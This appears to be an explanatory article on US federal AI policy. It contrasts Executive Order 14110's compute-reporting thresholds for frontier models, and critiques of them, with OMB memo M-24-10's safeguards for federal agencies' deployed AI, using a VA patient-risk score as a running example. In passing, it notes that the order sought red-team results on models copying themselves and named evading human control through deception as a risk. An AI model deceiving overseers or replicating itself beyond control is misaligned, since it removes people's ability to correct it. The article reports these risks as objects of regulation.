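# US federal AI policy: compute thresholds for frontier models and rules for deployed systems

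## Two ways to decide which AI the government regulates

Between October 2022 and March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the US federal government drew up two kinds of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The first required anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government about it. The second set safeguards for uses of AI that could affect somebody's rights or safety, whatever the system's size. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the first in January 2025. His budget office replaced the second that April with a shorter text that kept most of its structure.

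The two tests can cover very different systems. Suppose a company is training a language model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. Meanwhile, a hospital scores its patients with a formula that multiplies a few dozen facts about each person, such as age and past admissions, by fixed weights and adds up the results. Nurses phone the patients with the highest scores. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It can cover the language model before anyone uses it. The hospital's score takes far too little computation to reach such a threshold, although a bad weight in it could send help to the wrong people for years. Under a rule based on use, the hospital has duties as soon as it relies on the score, provided the rule covers that hospital, but the language model is not regulated until somebody puts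 it to a sensitive use.

The hospital example is partly real. The Department of Veterans Affairs ranks patients with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current AI boom. Friedler and Selbst note this in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a history of the federal rules for deployed systems (those in actual use). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, worked on those rules in the Biden White House, so the history is partly an insider's account.

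### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

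For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the six comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

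For a model with one trillion parameters trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or almost exactly 10^26 operations, which Biden's order used as its main threshold. If the hospital's score has 100 weights and an analyst fits them by going through the records of five million patients 100 times, the same formula gives 3 × 10^11 operations, some 300 trillion times fewer. A compute threshold low enough to include the score would also include much of the statistics that people do on laptops.

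Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, N includes only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate this about thirtyfold. The trillion-parameter model above therefore reaches 10^26 operations on 16.7 trillion tokens only if every parameter is active for every token. With 50 billion active, it would need more than 330 trillion tokens.

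A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Erben and colleagues put this share at 20% to 60% for language models. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% of peak, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A company planning such a large industrial project knows roughly how big it will be before it starts.

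Neither method is exact. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the European Union's AI Act let developers use either one, with an error of up to 30%. Estimates are often so far from the threshold that the error hardly matters. *Thomson* (2026) describes a language model whose developers put its training compute at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25. Even if their chips had run at full speed throughout, the figure would have been only 7.1 × 10^23.

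Which operations to include in the total is more debatable. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the first and largest training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% and many firms might repeat it. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the finished model. The Commission's guidelines include even more. If a developer has another model write private training examples and keeps only the best tenth, the computation used to write the discarded examples counts too. Biden's order referred to the "quantity of computing power" used in training without defining which operations counted, and left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce.

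### What each kind of document can do

How much any of this mattered to a company or an agency depended on the sort of paper it was written on.

In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper on how automated systems should treat people. A disclaimer in the paper described it as "non-binding" and added that it was not US government policy, so agencies and companies were free to follow or ignore it.

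A president uses an executive order to instruct federal agencies, which must obey within the limits of the law. The next president can revoke it with a signature. An order cannot impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has already given the president the power to do so. For the compute threshold, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

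The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal agencies' spending and management on the president's behalf. Its memoranda bind the agencies and are usually far more specific than an executive order. They bind private companies only indirectly, when an agency writes the same conditions into a contract. A later administration can rewrite the memoranda.

A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, so it normally outlasts the president who signed it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance for agencies on their use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 essentially repeated the instruction. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), issued by OMB director Shalanda Young and better known as M-24-10, cited both statutes and Biden's order as the basis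 for OMB's safeguards. The safeguards therefore had a legal basis that did not depend on the order. Congress had passed nothing comparable for the compute threshold, which rested on the order and on a general power in an old law.

The main events came in this order:

- 4 October 2022: OSTP publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Friedler and Selbst credit the surge of public attention with a flurry of White House activity over the following year.
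- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: OMB publishes a draft of its memorandum. It takes comments until 5 December, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to them.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issues the final memorandum, M-24-10.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.

### One order with both rules in it

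The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains both compute thresholds for frontier models and rules for deployed systems. Its text therefore does not support the view that a camp worried about civil rights won in 2022 and a camp worried about dangerous models took over in 2023.

In section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's name for large general models that pose a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to pose one. This duty and a parallel one for owners of very large computing clusters make up the compute reporting rule. In section 10.1, he gave OMB 150 days to write minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and he named the Blueprint as a source for them. OMB issued the practices in M-24-10 on the 150th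 day.

Friedler and Selbst conclude that work on the safeguards was clearly in progress before Biden signed the order. The White House had announced in May 2023 that a draft was coming, and OMB published the 26-page draft two days after the signing. The order added a deadline and an explicit instruction to take practices from the Blueprint, such as giving people notice and letting them appeal to a human. These practices had been voluntary in 2022 but became requirements for federal agencies.

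OSTP had addressed the Blueprint to both private and public users of automated systems, but M-24-10 covered only federal agencies' own use of AI, including systems they bought. A private hospital using the same patient score as the Department of Veterans Affairs had no new duties. The order also exempted AI inside national security systems. The compute reporting rule did apply to private companies, but only to the few with enough chips. It required them to report their safety tests but set no safety standard that a model had to pass.

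The two rules imposed different duties, and one system could fall under both. If an agency had used a model above the threshold to decide benefit claims, the developer would have had to report to the government and the agency would have had to provide safeguards for claimants. People mostly disagreed about which rule deserved more of the government's attention, how much legal force each should have, and whether rules on use should extend to private business.

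Supporters of compute thresholds wanted the government to know about the most capable models before anyone could misuse, steal or lose control of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) expected deployment rules to be part of any regulatory system but thought them inadequate on their own against the most severe risks. Heim and Koessler called the compute threshold an "initial filter" and wrote that most requirements for AI should not depend on it.

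Those who emphasized how AI is used wanted to protect people whom automated systems already affected in housing, credit, policing or medical care. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer gave this as the Blueprint's purpose when they announced it in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Others who doubted the value of counting operations favored a different remedy. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the focus on operations misplaced and argues for more attention to data.

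The Trump administration objected to Biden's version of both approaches. Its January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which Friedler and Selbst quote, set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The administration wanted to place fewer federal conditions on developers and have the government adopt AI faster, with no separate attention to equity.

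## How the compute reporting rule worked and where it fell short

Section 4.2 of Biden's order was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Biden used the act only to require reports, so companies did not have to ask permission before training or releasing a model.

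A company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy and run), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

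Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had, even if they trained nothing on it. Under another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

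### Which models and clusters counted

Section 3 of the order defined a dual-use foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that generally learned without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be very good, or easily modified to become very good, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

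A developer can't know for certain before training whether a model will have these abilities. Biden therefore told Commerce to define measurable technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until it did, the text in the Federal Register set these triggers:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
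- a cluster in a single data centre, with machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its theoretical maximum speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days and pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. At 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

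A developer could also cross the main threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster too small to report. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days with less than a third of the reportable capacity, so its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

### The lower threshold for biology

Section 4.2 does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The likely reason is that biological models are far smaller than general models but could contribute to an unusually serious kind of harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warned in comments to NIST that AI tools trained on biological data could help people engineer weapons more dangerous than natural pathogens. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the computation that general models need, so a single limit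 of 10^26 would have missed them.

The lower threshold of 10^23 operations also meant that the rule could cover much smaller organisations. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic. At the same price, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000.

The threshold for biological models fits badly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A protein model learns from protein sequences, which are hardly "broad data", and many such models have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. If a model had to meet the definition as well as pass the threshold, the biological threshold would have covered almost no models. But section 4.2(b) applies the interim figures to "any model", so they could also be read as standing alone. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*,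 a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, took this second view. It makes better sense of the biological figure, although the reports themselves were supposed to be about dual-use foundation models.

Epoch found that the word "primarily" left a further gap. A developer could train a general model with 10^25 operations, include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as a minority of the data, and not have to report it. The language model Galactica-120B used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on biological databases, but it probably fell outside the rule because they were not its primary data.

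### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, BIS proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations or any new large cluster planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting to BIS.

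BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

The proposal also raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, so a company could no longer avoid reporting just by splitting a fast-linked cluster between buildings. It counted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as training. But the trigger was a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and BIS gave no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

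BIS left biological models to "a separate survey", but it's unclear whether the agency ever issued one. The main rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^26 or 10^25 operations. Better data and training methods let developers get more from each operation. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

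Hooker's comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure size in parameters, while the order's threshold was in operations. By the formula for training compute, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes more operations (7.2 × 10^23) than one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens (4.2 × 10^23). The leaderboard shows that small models improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came without extra computation.

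Another of Hooker's objections, that the training total leaves out computation spent at inference, when the model is answering, has held up better. A developer can make a finished model more capable by having it reason at length before replying, or write many answers and select the best. Hooker cited estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

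Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, which correlates with its capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy". They still want it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A company can tune a model to do worse on a particular test, but with the same training methods it can't cut compute much without making the model worse. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and use the results to decide which safeguards to require.

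Hooker would also keep compute as one measure among several, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Hooker proposed ranking models on an index of risk measures and examining the top 5% to 10%. But a regulator can calculate such an index only when there is a model to test, and BIS wanted notice up to six months before a training run. No other measure is obviously as good as compute for giving advance notice of a model's size. Compute is a poor way to judge the danger of a finished model, but Biden's order used it only to trigger reports.

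Since 2024, training compute has become a less reliable way to identify the most capable models. The news site Transformer once defended thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Its later article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If models of similar capability can fall on either side of 10^26, a regulator that wants to see all the most capable models needs a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested a margin of about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements to a trained model. They expected any breakdown in the relationship between compute and capability to be gradual, and such a margin works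 only if they are right.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Developers can also reach high capability by building on someone else's model. Fine-tuning adds little to the total training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), distillation can produce comparable abilities with much less training compute, potentially below the threshold.

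*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models, and treats techniques like these as problems for the law to address. One remedy is to count more of the computation, as BIS did with fine-tuning, but the effect is small. If fine-tuning adds 1% to the computation, counting it puts a model over the threshold only if the original training already reached about 99% of it.

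Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth to train a student. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the full set takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including the ones kept, adds less than 10^24. Even if the discarded tokens are counted, the total is about a fifth of the American threshold, though it would exceed the European one of 10^25.

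Another remedy is to let the regulator use criteria other than compute. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU can classify a model as high-impact based on benchmarks and other indicators, whatever its training compute. That would cover a strong student model. Biden's interim triggers included no such provision, although Commerce could have added one when it set the permanent conditions.

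Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that training a model across separate locations could undermine compute thresholds. Sites joined by slow connections would have escaped the cluster trigger. The 10^26 trigger would still have applied to the model because it counted operations wherever they took place, but the government would have had a harder time checking the developer's figure.

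### Too broad, too heavy or too weak

Hooker also objected that the thresholds left out almost every model in use, including many that already caused harm, while governments were short of technical staff. Heim and Koessler answer that discrimination in hiring or public services depends on how people use a system, so rules on use should deal with it. They are right about what a threshold is for, but that doesn't settle how a government should divide a small staff between applying thresholds and regulating use. Hooker reasonably asked officials to name the future risks they had in mind.

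Industry critics complained that the rule would burden open-source developers. In 2024 that burden was mostly hypothetical. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, among the largest models whose weights anyone could download, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, well under half the threshold. The concern was more plausible for later years, because each new generation of open models would come closer to the threshold. Companies had to describe how they protected their weights, which was awkward for a developer that planned to publish them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* asked for thresholds that adjust over time and clearer rules on counting operations, and the government could have made both changes while still requiring reports.

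Critics also said that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act. BIS replied in its proposal that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already relied on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies could supply advanced models that were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with such models. This argument fits the Act's language on industrial studies fairly well, though it best supports a one-off survey. Quarterly reports with no end date that ask whether a model might replicate itself look more like safety regulation. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

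Some safety advocates thought the rule was too weak because section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a model, even if its test results were alarming. The order also did not require companies to run the tests. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies to test anyway, since reporting no results would look irresponsible. This pressure depends on companies caring what the government thinks of them.

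A power to halt training would have needed a firmer legal basis than a law for gathering information, and a better measure of danger than a count of operations. Heim and Koessler's general principle is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Hyperdimensional's essay starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the order's threshold a "plausible first draft" for getting the big labs to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for anything more demanding.

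### How many models cross the lines

No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Epoch's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only two with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

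Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4's training compute was between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model may not have crossed the reporting threshold. When developers publish no details, Epoch often estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty is an argument for mandatory reports, because outsiders often can't tell which models exceed the threshold.

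The available figures for the end of 2026 are projections. Epoch's middle scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) instead projects the world's total AI computation and divides it among models of different sizes. Its median is 81 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Some of these models will come from developers outside American jurisdiction.

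| Date | Models above 10^26 operations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | none officially reported | Heim and Koessler |
| Mid-2025 | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | about 30 (projection) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 81 (projection) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | over 200 (projection) | Epoch AI |

A fixed threshold goes from covering a handful of companies to covering a whole industry within a few years. In Epoch's middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would cross a threshold set at ten times the current largest run after about 18 months.

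Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady workload for a small office. But a model worth watching in 2025 would fall below the threshold as others grew, even though it had become no safer. Heim and Koessler point out that if the danger lies in a particular level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time. If officials mainly want to see what is new at the frontier, they should raise it. Biden told Commerce to keep the figures up to date but didn't say which of these aims to follow.

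The biological count is much smaller and less certain. In its survey after the order, Epoch found one model over the threshold of 10^23 operations, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker cited the same research but overstated the count by writing that "several models" were over the threshold. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, so they would not normally have met the definition of a "covered U.S. person" in BIS's later proposal.

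A newer Epoch AI database lists 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Few have compute estimates, but those run as high as 10^24 operations, ten times the old threshold of 10^23. Epoch doesn't say how many models exceed that threshold. It concludes that data limits progress in biological AI more than computation does, and that computation may matter even less for the abilities that invite misuse. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and universities built most of them. The old threshold would have required reports on a few of the largest models and left out most of the field.

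## How the rules for deployed systems worked and where they fell short

While the Commerce Department was preparing its survey of developers, OMB was turning a set of principles into requirements for federal agencies. The principles came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which OSTP listed five things people should be able to expect from an automated system that affects them:

- The system is safe and it works.
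- It doesn't discriminate.
- It protects their data.
- They know when it is in use and can get an explanation of its results.
- They can turn to a human if it fails or if they want to contest what it did.

OSTP meant these principles to cover any system, public or private, that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. The ideas were familiar by then. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles, more than half of which included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. OSTP went further by adding a technical companion on how to carry out each principle, but the companion had no more legal force than the rest of the paper.

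### From white paper to memorandum

Biden's order told OMB to draw on both the Blueprint and NIST's risk management framework. NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so one with a high tolerance for risk could follow it and change almost nothing. OMB followed the Blueprint instead and named the kinds of harm that agencies had to manage.

M-24-10 took some of its wording directly from the OSTP document. Both say that testing should follow "domain-specific best practices, when available" and match the conditions of actual use as closely as possible. OSTP had written that the possible outcomes of testing should include not deploying the system. In M-24-10, Young made adequate testing mandatory and told agencies not to use a system unless the results showed that it would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control. Friedler worked on both documents,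 but the matching sentences are independent evidence that one led to the other.

The rules for deployed systems left out most of the Blueprint's privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst attribute this partly to officials who thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already protected privacy well enough.

### Which systems counted

Under M-24-10, "no system should be considered too simple" to count as AI because it had few parameters or little training data. The definition excluded systems that only followed rules written by people. A medical score therefore counted as AI if an analyst fitted its weights to patient records, but not if a committee of doctors chose the same weights by hand, even though patients would get the same results.

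An AI system was rights-impacting if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. These definitions were narrower than OSTP's test, which required only the potential for a meaningful impact.

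"Principal basis" is hard to apply when a person makes the final decision. A nurse may phone a patient because of a high risk score, because of something in the patient's file, or both. OMB made this easier with two long lists of uses that agencies had to presume were safety- or rights-impacting, such as controlling electrical grids, detecting gunshots, matching faces and screening tenants. The lists used a wider test, which required only that the AI "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could overrule the presumption for a particular system, but only with a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days.

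The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ranks patients by its Care Assessment Needs score. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the score as six models that predict hospitalisation, death, or either, over 90 days and over a year, from data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and past use of VA care. VA staff see updated scores every week. The models are far below any compute threshold, but both of OMB's lists include health-risk assessments and "flagging patients for interventions", so the VA had to presume that the score affected safety and rights unless its chief AI officer found otherwise.

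### The minimum practices, applied to one score

An agency first had to write an impact assessment. For the Care Assessment Needs score, this meant stating its purpose, giving evidence of its benefit, explaining why AI suited the job better than the alternatives, identifying the people it would affect most, and judging the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use the system. The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions and have it independently reviewed. The reviewers could work for the same agency if they had no direct part in developing the system.

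After that the agency had to keep monitoring the system, with a human review and a new test at least once a year. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) illustrates what such a test can find. Kolla, Linn and colleagues examined a version of the VA score that the VA had trained on records from 2016 and deployed in January 2019. They recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year and checked who was hospitalized or died within 90 days. Of the veterans whose 2016 scores were in the top tenth, 18.3% were hospitalized or died. For 2020 scores the figure was 14.3%, and the model wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people.

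Most of that drop occurred because the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period. The score always flags a tenth of patients, so when there are fewer true cases, a smaller share of the patients it flags will be true cases, even if it ranks them as well as before. The score caught about 48% of the true cases in both years. An agency that tracked only the share of flagged patients who were true cases might conclude that the model had broken. If it tracked only the share of true cases caught, it would miss that staff were spending more of their time on patients who turned out not to need it. M-24-10 required monitoring but left the choice of measures to the agency.

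For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to compare performance across demographic groups and check whether a model could be using other facts as stand-ins for characteristics such as race. The VA's models leave out race, but List and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis suggesting that they may miss Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. Age has the most influence on these predictions, and Black veterans die younger on average, so a model that relies heavily on age may underestimate their risk. VA researchers were working on this before OMB required it in M-24-10, so their work can't be credited to the memo. The requirement would have made more difference at an agency with no such programme.

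The remaining practices gave rights to individuals. Agencies had to consult affected communities, tell people about adverse decisions, and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human or opt out of the AI. These rights work well for someone whose claim an agency has refused, but they fit the VA score badly. A veteran with too low a score doesn't get a phone call, so there may be no decision to announce, and the veteran may not know there is anything to appeal. People affected by a system like this depend much more on the agency's own testing than on their right to complain.

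### An older warning about patient scores

The best-known evidence of such a problem dates from 2019, three years before the Blueprint. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, and compared patients' scores with how ill they were. The algorithm used predicted health costs as a measure of need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, which summarizes the study, explains that Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill White patients and received lower scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

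According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that their results might not apply elsewhere. The study therefore shows that a serious error of this kind can go unnoticed in routine use, but it does not show how common such errors are. The researchers later built a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

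The mistake was to predict costs instead of illness, so more training computation would not have fixed it. The comparison between groups in M-24-10 could have exposed the mistake, but only if an agency compared the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were. An agency that checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs might have found nothing wrong.

### The deadline and the 2024 inventory

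Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the practices in place for each covered use or stop using the AI. OMB could extend the deadline once, by up to a year, if the agency explained why it couldn't comply and how it was limiting the risks in the meantime. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

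Most agencies also had to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. From 2024 they had to mark the uses that affected rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) and the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* give the totals for mid-December 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* has updated figures from three days after Trump took office.

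| | 16 December 2024 | 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting | 37 | 41 |
| AI uses | 1,757 | 2,133 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting uses | 227 | 351 |
| Of these, uses with an extension | 206 | no total given |
| Waivers | no total given | no total given |
| Source | FedScoop, CIO Council | OMB |

The number of rights- or safety-impacting uses rose by 124 between the two dates. OMB lists exactly 124 such uses at the Justice Department, so late reporting by that department probably explains the rise.

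Extensions covered 91% of the sensitive uses in the December count. In *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", which understates how common they were. Martorana also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. At least seven in ten uses therefore had both a finished assessment and an extension, so many agencies were missing some of the practices but not all. Agencies were further behind on appeals, as fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had an established way for people to contest a result or opt out.

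OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to report waivers too, but the published summaries don't give a total. The Defense Department, which was exempt from the inventory, said in its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it had no waivers.

Agencies decided for themselves which AI uses to mark as safety- or rights-impacting. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that the VA marked 145 of its uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services marked only 4 of its 271. The VA runs the country's largest integrated healthcare network and many of its AI uses are medical devices, which explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

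The quality of the reports varied just as much. Friedler and Selbst found that the VA had extensions for almost all its sensitive uses but had written careful assessments of the rest. VA staff recorded, for example, that doctors might rely too much on a model that predicts suicide risk and that the model's performance was declining. The Justice Department took no extensions, and it listed the key risks of every working system it had to assess as "None". These systems included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known problems of false alerts, and biometric systems of a kind known to carry a risk of bias. Judged only by the deadline, the Justice Department had the better record. OMB could check whether agencies met the deadline, but it lacked the staff and specialist knowledge to judge thousands of systems itself.

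### Exemptions and waivers

Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, objected to the exemptions for national security and intelligence. M-24-10 did not cover AI used as part of a national security system, and the minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies. The same face-matching software could therefore require bias testing at a border post but not at an intelligence agency, where the people affected are less likely to find out about a mistake.

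Biden's order left national security uses to a separate memorandum, and the Defense Department said it was applying the practices to its own rights- and safety-impacting uses. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for not publishing details of some systems, but a weaker one for skipping internal testing or independent review by cleared reviewers.

The groups also objected to waivers. The phrase "unacceptable impediment" left much to the judgement of an official who was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. However, chief AI officers could not delegate the decision, and they had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver where the law allowed. There is no published total, so it's impossible to say whether agencies abused the power. Extensions, which OMB itself approved, mattered more in the first year.

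### Private business

M-24-10 bound only federal agencies, so extending its practices to private hospitals, landlords or employers would have needed other legal powers or an act of Congress.

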